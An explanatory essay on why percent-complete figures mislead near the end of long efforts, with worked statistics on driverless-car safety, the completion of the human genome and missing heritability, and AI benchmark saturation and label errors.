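A larger fleet encounters more of these situations, and engineers can then fix how the cars handle them. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing the failure might never make the cars acceptably safe. Squair wrote in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (2018) that very rare events start to appear when a company increases its fleet tenfold.

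Two hypothetical fleets show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Both begin with one surprise every 100,000 miles, and in both, engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it happens.

- In a light-tailed world there are 10 kinds of surprise, and each happens once per million miles. After 10 million miles the fleet has almost certainly met all ten, and the surprises have practically stopped.
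- In a heavy-tailed world there are 100,000 kinds, and each happens once per 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles the engineers have fixed about 100 kinds, and 99,900 remain. The rate of surprises has fallen by 0.1 percent.

If a kind of surprise happens at a rate r per mile, the probability that it has not appeared after M miles is e^(−rM). The expected rate of new kinds of surprise is the sum of r × e^(−rM) over all kinds. In the heavy-tailed world, that sum takes 6.9 billion miles to fall by half. Waymo averaged about 3.4 million miles a week in the year to June 2026, and driving 6.9 billion miles at that pace would take almost 40 years.

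The two worlds look the same at the start, so a forecaster can't use the overall failure rate to tell them apart. The number of recent failures of a kind nobody had seen before is a better clue. Statisticians can also use Good–Turing estimation to estimate the rate of unseen kinds from the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Waymo's crash record doesn't fit the extreme heavy-tailed case, in which most crashes come from one-off surprises and fixing the ones already seen hardly changes the rate. Its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in the first 71.1 million miles. By 271.3 million miles the total was about 80, so the next 200 million miles added only about 46. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, a drop too large to be chance. Waymo had 71 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers over the earlier miles and about 86 percent fewer over the later ones. The mix of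 cities changed over the period, but the human benchmark stayed almost the same.

Koopman's 2018 argument allows for some of this improvement. He was criticising the practice of fixing surprises one by one, and he accepted that engineers could do better by generalising to whole classes of unusual situations. A method that handles intersections well can prevent thousands of different crashes.

But the crash record can't rule out a heavy tail hidden by the average. Suppose the cars also had rare, unfixable failures that together caused one crash every 50 million miles. Over the later 200 million miles, these would have added about four crashes to a total of 46, and nobody could have distinguished them from the others.

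The recalls further support Koopman's argument but also complicate it. The cases grouped under "closed freeway lane" included closed ramps, gaps between cones and moving police roadblocks, and software that handles one may not handle another. Waymo's own update created the school bus failure, so the list of rare failures can grow even as engineers work through it, a possibility that neither invented fleet includes.

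### Leaving the hard cases out

A company can offer a finished service without solving every rare case, because it can exclude some of them. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, which means they drive themselves only under specified conditions, which the company can change.

Suppose a fleet has 10 serious incidents per million miles, and six of them happen on freeways, which account for a tenth of its driving. If the operator takes the cars off freeways, it loses a tenth of the service, and the rate falls to about 4.4 per million miles. The cars drive no better than before, but "percent done" is now measured against a smaller total that leaves out much of the difficult remainder.

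This works best when someone can recognise the danger in advance. Maps show where the freeways are, and forecasts give some warning of floods. School buses run at known hours, so Waymo could probably have avoided many of them if it had accepted the Texas request. An officer who steps out of view at an intersection gives no such warning, and any car that drives in cities has to cope with that.

Remote assistance is another way to deal with what the software can't handle. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that recent recalls have made it feel as though the industry might be losing to edge cases. He calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. The Austin case supports his concern. The blackout exposed a limit on capacity, because a small staff can handle rare requests for help from a large fleet only if they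 don't all come at once.

Whether a company fixes a rare situation or excludes it from its service matters a great deal for forecasts. The prediction that driverless taxis would serve San Francisco came true while cars that could drive themselves wherever people do remained far off. A restriction can make a useful service available years earlier, but it leaves the excluded driving unsolved. Freeway driving counted as finished in late June 2026 and as unfinished again by mid-November.

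### How many miles would prove the cars safe?

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, so self-driving cars must travel an enormous distance before anyone can show that they cause fewer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was below the US average. That average was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

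If deaths happen independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in M miles is e^(−rM). For 95 percent confidence, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver should have no more than a 5 percent chance of getting through the test without a death:

e^(−rM) = 0.05, so rM = ln 20 ≈ 3.

Under the rule of three, M miles without an event show with 95 percent confidence that the event's rate is below about 3/M. For a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, M is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo now covers it in about a year and a half because it runs thousands of cars as a paid service.

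Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles does not prove that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The total is almost exactly what the calculation requires, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and at least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74, and the necessary distance rises to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it rises to about 580 million.

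At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, but by chance they would have one or none about a fifth of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock argue in their paper that measures besides side-by-side comparisons are needed, according to *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog.

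Waymo's cars have already driven more than enough miles to show a much lower rate of serious injuries than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities Waymo has served longest. That result doesn't cover freeways or cities with heavy snow, which neither Waymo's figures nor its human benchmark include.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same during the test. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in where the cars drive could invalidate the earlier experience. The faulty school bus software came out on August 20, 2025, and its replacement on November 5, eleven weeks later. Even if every car had used the faulty version for all eleven weeks, the fleet would have driven only 22 million miles on it, at 2 million miles a week. With no deaths over that distance, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below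 about 14 per 100 million miles, which is more than twelve times the human average.

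## The human genome: the last 8 percent and the missing heritability

The human genome has a definite length of about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, so anyone can calculate what percentage has been read. That percentage still misled people, first by making the Human Genome Project look hopeless when it was on schedule, and later by making it look almost finished. The project's leaders declared it complete in 2003 with about 92 percent of the bases read, and most of the other 8 percent was not read until 2022.

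Geneticists also track how much of the variation among people in traits such as height they can trace to DNA. For height, the reported figure has risen from about 5 percent to 71 percent, but those two percentages measure different things.

### Kurzweil's seven doublings

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a deadline of 2005. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has often used it to show how badly people judge exponential growth. In his account (Kurzweil, 2007), biologists had read one ten-thousandth of the genome by 1989 and doubted that anyone could read the rest in 15 years. Halfway through, the project was 1 percent done and the sceptics felt vindicated. But the amount read was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take 1 percent past 100 percent.

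Going from 1 percent of the genome to all of it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64, doublings. Starting from one ten-thousandth takes exactly twice as many, log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29. So if the total sequenced doubles at a steady rate, a project that starts at one ten-thousandth should be 1 percent done halfway through its schedule. If reaching 1 percent takes seven and a half years, a linear forecast would put the end 750 years after the start.

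*The Six Epochs*, a chapter from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, illustrates the argument with a lake. Lily pads cover less than 1 percent of it when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it when he returns a few weeks later. Every part of the lake is equally easy for the lilies to cover, and the argument applies to the genome only if every part of it is equally easy to sequence.

Kurzweil was explaining a success after the fact, and his figures vary. Kurzweil (2006) says the Human Genome Project was only 2 percent done after ten years, which is far too low. It had finished almost 19 percent by March 2000.

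### The record of finished bases

The project counted a base as finished only if it belonged to a long, gapless stretch with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999) gives totals for 1998. Another total comes from *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), by the two largest sequencing centres, the Sanger Centre in Britain and Washington University's in St. Louis. The later figures come from an unofficial tally, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, and its companion page, *Methods*. The minimum length of a stretch varied slightly between these counts.

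| Date | Finished bases | Share of the 3.055 billion now known |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 84 million | 2.8% |
| September 1998 | 190 million | 6.2% |
| Late 1998 | 227 million | 7.4% |
| March 2000 | 571 million | 18.7% |
| May 2004 | 2,851 million | 93.3% |
| March 2006 | 2,858 million | 93.6% |

In February 1998, about halfway through, the project was nearly 3 percent complete, not 1 percent as Kurzweil said. If progress had doubled every year from there, it would have reached 100 percent in April 2003, the month the project's leaders announced completion. But in late 1998 the world's laboratories were finishing about 3 million bases a week, and a linear forecast from that rate would have put completion in about 2017.

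But the doubling forecast was partly lucky, because the finished total grew faster than Kurzweil's curve at first and more slowly later, and the two errors happened to cancel. Until March 2000 the total doubled about every nine months. It then grew almost in a straight line, from 24 percent in June 2000 to 55 percent in November 2001. Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* quotes the November figure from Francis Collins, the US project's leader. The remaining work took another 17 months.

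The project also planned for the low percentages of its early years. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001), an essay from the US genome institute, explains that the project first mapped the chromosomes, improved its machines and practised on smaller genomes. Pilot work on the human sequence began only in the mid-1990s. A forecaster who counted sequenced human bases therefore missed most of what the project had produced, including the tools that later sped it up.

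The speed came from a deliberate effort rather than a trend that would have continued by itself. In February 1999, when less than 15 percent of the genome had been sequenced even in rough form, Collins proposed increasing output tenfold within months. A private rival, Celera Genomics, had entered the race the year before. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos write in *The Human Genome Project* that earlier attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed. This one succeeded, although the new sequencing machines worked badly for the first few months. By January 2000 the 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, as many as the best-equipped laboratory of the mid-1980s had read in a day.

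Some people did forecast the result. In 1998, with about 6 percent of the genome finished worldwide, the Sanger and Washington University teams were confident of completing it by 2005, based on their production plans and steady improvements to existing methods. Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?* records a bet made the same year between the biologist who kept its tally and a colleague, Trey Ideker. Ideker would pay $1 if the finished total at the end of 2005 was below 2.6 billion bases and receive $3 if it was above 2.8 billion. Those terms are fair only if a shortfall is three times as likely as an overshoot. The total was 2.86 billion and Ideker collected, but both men had come within about 6 percent of the answer when almost all the work remained.

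### Three percentages on one day

On June 26, 2000, the project announced a working draft, a rough version of the sequence with many gaps. A British project manager told reporters that the project had covered 97 percent of the genome. But according to Walgate's *Public or private?*, it had sequenced only 87 percent, and only 24 percent met the full standard of accuracy.

The draft had grown from 10 to 90 percent in 15 months, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*. At that rate, the project would have gone from 87 percent to finished within three months, but it took almost three years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), says the draft had about 150,000 gaps and the finished version fewer than 400. Robert Waterston, who ran the Washington University centre, called the final 10 percent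 the biggest challenge, according to Genome Biology (2003).

In June 2000, the project correctly predicted that filling the gaps would take two or three more years. It avoided the straight-line mistake because its staff knew that a draft base and a finished base were different units of progress, and that most of the careful work was still to come.

### Why the last 8 percent waited until 2022

The 99 percent announced in 2003 referred only to the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes, for which the original target was 95 percent. The project's leaders had never planned to read every base, according to Scientific American's *Completing the Human Genome Sequence (Again)*. The project had read about 92 percent of the whole genome, according to Drug Target Review's *First full sequence of a human genome completed*. This is slightly lower than the finished shares in the table because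 some of the sequence counted as finished was wrong.

On Kurzweil's scale, going from 92 to 100 percent takes 0.12 of a doubling, or about six weeks at one doubling a year, but it took 19 years. A linear forecast would have been too pessimistic. The finished total grew by less than 7 million bases between May 2004 and March 2006, and at that rate the last 197 million would have taken until about 2060.

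The obstacle was repetition in the DNA. Sequencing machines read short pieces of DNA, and scientists put the pieces in order by finding where they overlap. The project copied chunks of up to about 200,000 bases inside bacteria, then broke each chunk into fragments of around 2,000 bases. Ordering pieces by their overlaps works well where every stretch of DNA is different.

Assembling a genome from short fragments fails where the same sequence repeats many times. For example, a unit of DNA 45,000 bases long encodes part of the cell's protein-making machinery. The cells used for the first complete genome contain about 400 nearly identical copies of it, lined up in rows. A fragment of 2,000 bases from one copy fits almost equally well into all the others. A million more fragments would help scientists estimate the number of copies but not find their order, because those fragments would fit everywhere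 too. Scientists couldn't assemble these regions until a new tool arrived.

*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the project had made the problem worse. Repetitive DNA was hard to copy in bacteria, so less of it reached the sequencing machines. The reference sequence also mixed DNA from several people, and where their chromosomes differed on the two sides of a gap, nobody could close it because no chromosome matched both sides.

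Two new sequencing technologies each solved part of the problem. Oxford Nanopore's could read more than 100,000 bases at a time, enough to span many repeats, but early versions got more than 5 percent of the bases wrong. PacBio's newer HiFi method read about 20,000 bases at a time with an error rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose two copies of a repeat differ at one base in 1,000, so a stretch of 20,000 bases has 20 real differences. At a 5 percent error rate, a read of that stretch would also have about 1,000 errors, which would hide the differences. At 0.1 percent it would have only about 20, and comparing several overlapping reads can distinguish the real differences from the errors.

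Most HiFi errors were miscounts in runs of one letter, such as seven As read as six. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium therefore shortened every run to a single letter before comparing the reads. It assembled most of the genome from HiFi reads and used the longest Nanopore reads to choose between routes through the remaining tangles.

The consortium also chose a genome that was easier to assemble. People normally have two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and an assembler has to keep them apart. The consortium used cells from an abnormal pregnancy in which the father's DNA had doubled and the mother's was missing, so both versions were almost identical.

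These methods quickly ended the standstill. The first human genome read with PacBio's long reads had already closed or extended 55 percent of the remaining gaps, according to *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing*. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* dates the consortium's founding to 2019. The consortium finished the X chromosome in 2020 by closing its last 29 gaps, as *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* describes. It finished the other chromosomes in 2022, except for the Y, which the chosen cells lacked. The Y chromosome followed in 2023.

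The project's leaders knew what kind of gaps they were leaving. In their 2003 announcement, they said the gaps would need "individual research projects and new technologies" rather than more work on an industrial scale. The Sanger and Washington University teams had already named repetitive regions among the hardest in 1998. But nobody could predict from the percentage left when the gaps would be closed, because that depended on when somebody would build a machine with long and accurate reads.

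A small part of even the complete genome is unresolved. In three of the five rows of ribosomal units, the reads were too short to show the order of the copies, so the consortium chose a plausible one. Possible errors affect 0.3 percent of the sequence, compared with 8 percent of the old reference. Completing one genome also didn't make it routine to complete others. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a later study that completed 39 percent of the chromosomes in 65 ordinary genomes.

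### What the missing part contained

The consortium added nearly 200 million bases, about 6.5 percent of the genome. These bases contain 99 of the roughly 20,000 genes predicted to make proteins, or half a percent. More than nine-tenths of the sequence with no match in the old reference consists of repeats, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. So the 2003 announcement was right to say that the missing regions seemed to hold very few genes. For a scientist looking for genes, the project had been about 99 percent done.

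Scientists studying cell division needed the missing part much more, because it included the centromeres, where the cell's machinery attaches to each chromosome to pull the copies apart. Centromeres account for most of the new sequence. Some of the newly found genes also belong to families involved in disease.

Most other work did not have to wait for the last 8 percent. Scientists had identified fewer than 100 disease genes when the project began, and more than 1,400 by the time it was declared finished. Collins told The Scientist in 2003 that almost everybody looking for answers in the genome would find them in the finished part. The studies that linked thousands of genetic differences to common traits and diseases also used the incomplete reference. Their progress could be measured by the percentage of heritability they explained, but the missing part was harder to identify than the missing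 DNA sequence.

### Heritability and how to estimate it

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 0.8 for height means that genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variance in height in that population, not that genes supply 80 percent of any one person's height. The figure can change if the population or its living conditions change.

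Twins provided the classic way to estimate it. Identical twins share all their DNA and non-identical twins share half on average, so a trait with a large genetic component should make identical twins more alike. If h² is heritability and c is the similarity that comes from growing up together, the expected correlations are

identical twins: h² + c
non-identical twins: h²/2 + c.

Subtracting the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' and doubling the result gives h². If the correlations for height were 0.9 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. The method assumes that c is the same for both kinds of twin, which *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) calls its most important assumption. If identical twins also lead more similar lives, the estimate is too high.

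Twin studies give a total without identifying any of the DNA responsible. Genome-wide association studies look for it directly. They test a very large number of places where people's DNA commonly differs, called variants, and check at each one whether people with more copies of one version tend to be taller. If a fraction p of the copies in the population are of that version, and each copy adds β standard deviations of height, the variant explains

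2p(1 − p)β²

of the variance. A version with p = 0.5 that adds 0.03 standard deviations, about 2 millimetres, explains 0.045 percent.

Because these studies run so many tests, they need a very strict threshold to avoid false discoveries. A variant usually passes it when the number of people in the study multiplied by the share of variance the variant explains reaches about 30. Detecting the variant in this example would therefore take about 66,000 people. A variant with half the effect explains a quarter as much variance, so it would take four times as many people, about 264,000. As effects get smaller, studies must grow and each variant found explains less, although a larger study finds many new variants at once.

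### Height: from 5 percent to 71 percent

By around 2008, the first large association studies of height had found a few dozen variants that explained about 5 percent of the variance, while family studies suggested that genetic differences accounted for about 80 percent. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists possible explanations: common variants with effects too small to detect, rare variants, larger rearrangements of DNA, interactions between genes or between genes and environment, and family estimates that were too high. Ten years after the draft genome, Collins was still asking in *A genome story* where the rest of the heritability was.

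In 2010 Yang and colleagues found much of it without identifying a single new variant. Their method uses people who aren't close relatives but whose DNA happens to be slightly more or less alike. For two people i and j, with heights measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected product of their heights is

h² × A(i, j),

where A is their genetic similarity across all the measured variants. If pairs with more similar DNA also have more similar heights, the strength of that relationship gives the variance that all the variants explain together. For height it was about 45 percent. NHGRI (2019), summarising a talk by the geneticist Peter Visscher, concludes that most heritability had gone undetected because the individual effects were too small to pass the strict tests.

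This meant that about 40 percentage points beyond the 5 percent came from more common variants like those already found, and geneticists could expect to find them by studying more people. If the rest had depended on unknown kinds of DNA or on complicated interactions, larger studies of the same type would have found little. In 2022 Yengo and colleagues used data from more than 5 million people to identify about 12,000 variants that explained about 40 percent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, which is almost as much as common variants can explain in total.

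A gap remained between that total and the family estimates. To see whether rarer variants accounted for it, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues analysed the full genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database (*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, 2026). They included 40 million variants, some carried by fewer than one person in a thousand. Together, these explained 70.9 percent of the variance in height, compared with 88.2 percent in a family-based estimate from the same database.

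| What the figure counts for height | Share of variance | Share of the 88.2% family estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Variants identified by about 2008 | about 5% | about 6% |
| All common variants together, estimated in 2010 | about 45% | about 51% |
| Variants identified by 2022 | about 40% | about 45% |
| Common and rare variants together, from full genomes | 70.9% | 80% |

Across 34 traits and diseases, full genomes captured an average of 88 percent of the family-based heritability, with 68 points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. The estimate was only 34 percent for the length of the caps on chromosomes but 129 percent for a liver enzyme. The true share can't exceed 100 percent, so some of these estimates are noisy.

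### Missing variants or a faulty total?

The remaining 17 points for height could come from variants too rare for the study to capture, or from rearrangements that it did not measure. Or they may not exist, because the family estimate could be too high. Relatives share homes and habits as well as DNA, and statistical models can't always separate the effects. In that case, the gap is an error in the family estimate, and more sequencing won't close it.

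*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's ironically titled discussion of the new study, reports that people on both sides considered the argument settled but disagreed about the answer. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that three recent methods, applied to different sets of people, all put average heritability across traits at about 30 percent. It argues that models based on kinship mix in an unknown amount of environmental influence. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* argues that natural selection keeps a variant rare if it does enough harm, but that selection against most of the variants affecting these traits seems too weak to have kept many of them rare.

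Estimates from DNA also depend on statistical corrections. Tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which makes the genetic effects on height correlated across the genome. With one of their two methods, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of height at 86.2 percent before correcting for this and 70.2 percent after. The corrected figure agrees well with the estimate from their other method, so the correction is probably sound. Still, this one adjustment changed the estimate by 16 percentage points, about as much as all the heritability that is supposedly missing. Young had warned in 2019 that more sequence data would not solve such problems of method.

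### Attributed, identified and understood

The 71 percent for height is the share of variance attributed to DNA. Geneticists can calculate it without identifying the variants responsible, and it is the upper limit on how well anyone could predict height from the measured variants. The 40 percent is the share explained by variants they have identified individually. Neither figure shows how many of those variants anyone understands. The difference between explaining variance and understanding the variants behind it also matters when researchers measure how much of a neural network they have explained.

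An identified variant is often only a marker. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant can be associated with height just because it is close to one that affects height. Biologists have to find the variant that has the effect, work out which gene it influences and in which cells, and trace how that changes growth. They know least about how to do this for variants outside genes, which don't alter a protein directly. In the full-genome study, DNA outside the protein-coding parts of genes accounted for, on average, about 83 percent of the heritability found. Wainschtein and colleagues write that the nature and effect size of most causal variants remain largely unknown.

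The remaining work therefore differs greatly for each figure. By 2010 geneticists could see that bigger studies would raise the share explained by identified common variants from 5 percent towards 45 percent, and doing so took about 12 years. They can raise the share attributed to DNA further only if the missing variants exist, which is still in dispute. For mechanisms, there is no agreed total from which to calculate a percentage. Someone who wants to predict height can use all 12,000 variants without knowing how any of them works, but a company that wants to develop a drug based on one has to start with the biology of that variant.

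## AI benchmarks near a perfect score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, graded with an answer key or automatic tests, that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. By September 2026 this was so common that *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a new model, used "saturates" as praise. The model had scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

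The last few percent that models miss on a benchmark can reflect real failures, faulty questions or both. Reviewers who checked the remaining errors on two well-known benchmarks attributed about half of them to faults in the benchmark. But when researchers asked models the same easy questions several times, they found many more failures than a single score showed. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, models went from solving almost none to solving almost all within months.

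### How chance and faulty questions affect a high score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model would answer 95 percent of all questions like these correctly. Its score on this particular set depends partly on luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0097,

or about one percentage point. So the model will usually score between 93 and 97 percent. A slightly better model with a true score of 96 percent makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but if the two models' luck is independent, the worse one will still come out ahead about a fifth of the time. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the failures, and 500 questions can't reliably show that either.

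Adding questions to a benchmark would reduce the effect of luck on scores, but not the effect of label errors, which are questions whose official answer or grading is wrong or ambiguous. If 25 of a benchmark's 500 questions have a wrong official answer, a perfect model scores about 95 percent. A model that scores 94 percent has correctly answered 470 of the 475 sound questions, or 98.9 percent.

These errors also distort the trend. Suppose the same developer's previous model scored 90 percent. Apparent mistakes have fallen from 50 to 30, a cut of 40 percent. But 25 of the mistakes in each count come from errors in the benchmark, so real mistakes have fallen from 25 to 5, a cut of 80 percent. Progress then seems to stop at 95 percent, even though a model with that score makes no real mistakes. Forecasters sometimes convert scores to log odds, a scale that stretches the region near 100 percent,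 but this doesn't help if the real ceiling is 95 percent and nobody knows it.

### What reviewers found in the remaining errors

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for computer vision for about a decade. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes made by a model that scored 96.3 percent on a version of the test that allows several correct labels per photograph.

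Five reviewers judged the disputed answers and discussed the ones they disagreed on. In one case the model had called a yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis looked like, and decided the model was right.

| What the reviewers decided | Apparent mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right, the case was unclear, or the official label was faulty | 298 | 44% |
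| A minor mistake, such as confusing two similar dog breeds | about 224 | 33% |
| A major mistake that most people would find obvious | about 154 | 23% |

Correcting the labels raised the same model's score to 97.9 percent and cut its failure rate by more than 40 percent.

The answer key was especially unreliable for labels that older models had not proposed. Earlier researchers had built the key by checking the older models' labels for each photograph, but 221 of the 676 apparent mistakes were labels that none of those models had proposed for the photograph in question. In 140 of these 221 cases, the reviewers sided with the new model or found the official label wrong. A key like this can become less reliable as models improve, because better models give more answers that nobody has checked.

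Still, the 154 major mistakes were real, including one in which the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues made a separate test from 68 major mistakes that several top models made, and they thought future models should get a nearly perfect score on it.

Label errors can also make a problem look more finished than it is, because developers may assume that all the remaining mistakes are noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous ones, and called the results platinum benchmarks. If all the remaining mistakes had been noise, the best models should have scored 100 percent on the easy benchmarks, but they still failed some elementary-school maths problems. Some of the failures followed patterns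 that nobody had noticed before.

The most consequential audit was of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests used to grade its work. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers screen a larger collection, with three reviewing each problem. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slow progress.

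It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent had serious faults:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem could be passed only by creating a function called "get_annotation", a name that its description never mentioned.
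- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had a mixture of faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found about 82 faulty, or 16 percent of the full set. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the leading model would already have solved about 97 percent of the remaining problems. Someone who took its score of 80.9 percent at face value would have thought about a fifth of the work remained. The number of faulty problems could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

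But the ceiling of 84 percent wasn't firm either. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It had apparently learned about some of the fixes in training, because the projects are public. On one problem, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model recalled its name from the software's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original fixes. The six-point gain amounted to only 30 problems, so remembered answers could account for much of it.

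OpenAI had a stake in judging the test because its own models had stalled on it, but it published evidence against its own model as well as the test, and it stopped reporting the score. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to retract that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

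If every broken task had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 70 percent. To reach 80.3 percent, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so a forecaster can't find the true ceiling just by subtracting their share from 100 percent.

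### Easy questions and consistent answers

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wanted to measure whether models get such questions right every time. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change things like the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

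Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on the usual measure, pass@1, which is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough for a family of questions. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries. On that measure, the five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

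The same models get about 3 percent of answers wrong but fail about 14 percent of families, because one wrong answer fails the whole family. That is about 1.5 nines for single answers and 0.85 for families.

Some of this drop is simple multiplication, but the size of the drop also contains information. Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its failures are scattered at random, the chance that all 16 are right is

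0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61.

The five models did much better than 61 percent, so their failures must be concentrated in certain families. If all the failures are in 14 percent of the families, the models get roughly a fifth of the answers in those families wrong. This concentration helps developers, who can look for what the difficult families have in common.

The remaining errors are often in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with those questions than with questions about text and symbols. More reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in AI, so a forecaster who extends that progress to the visual questions will probably be too optimistic. Solving them may require models with better visual perception.

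Kelly and colleagues call a model's best performance its ceiling and its reliable performance its floor. The ceiling matters most to a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can throw away the failures. A company that wants to process thousands of forms without checking them needs a high floor. The gap between the two can be much wider for software agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents attempted each task five times. They completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time.

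### Tests made from earlier failures

Humanity's First Exam doesn't show how often AI models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore leaves out the easy questions those models always got right, and there may be very many of them.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 very difficult questions collected from academics. They rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When they released the exam in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent and OpenAI's o1 8 percent. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4 percent, according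 to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

Filtering out questions that models can already answer largely determines an exam's starting score. Suppose academics submit 1,000 questions, and today's models can answer 900 of them. The organisers discard those and keep the other 100, on which the models score zero. A year later, a new model can answer 950 of the original 1,000, including 50 of the 100 in the exam. The top score has risen from 90 to 95 percent on the original questions, but from 0 to 50 percent on the exam.

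Both figures are correct, but people can misread them in opposite ways. Someone who sees only the exam's first scores may think AI knows almost nothing about these subjects. When the score then rises sharply, the same person may think AI has learned half of expert knowledge in a year.

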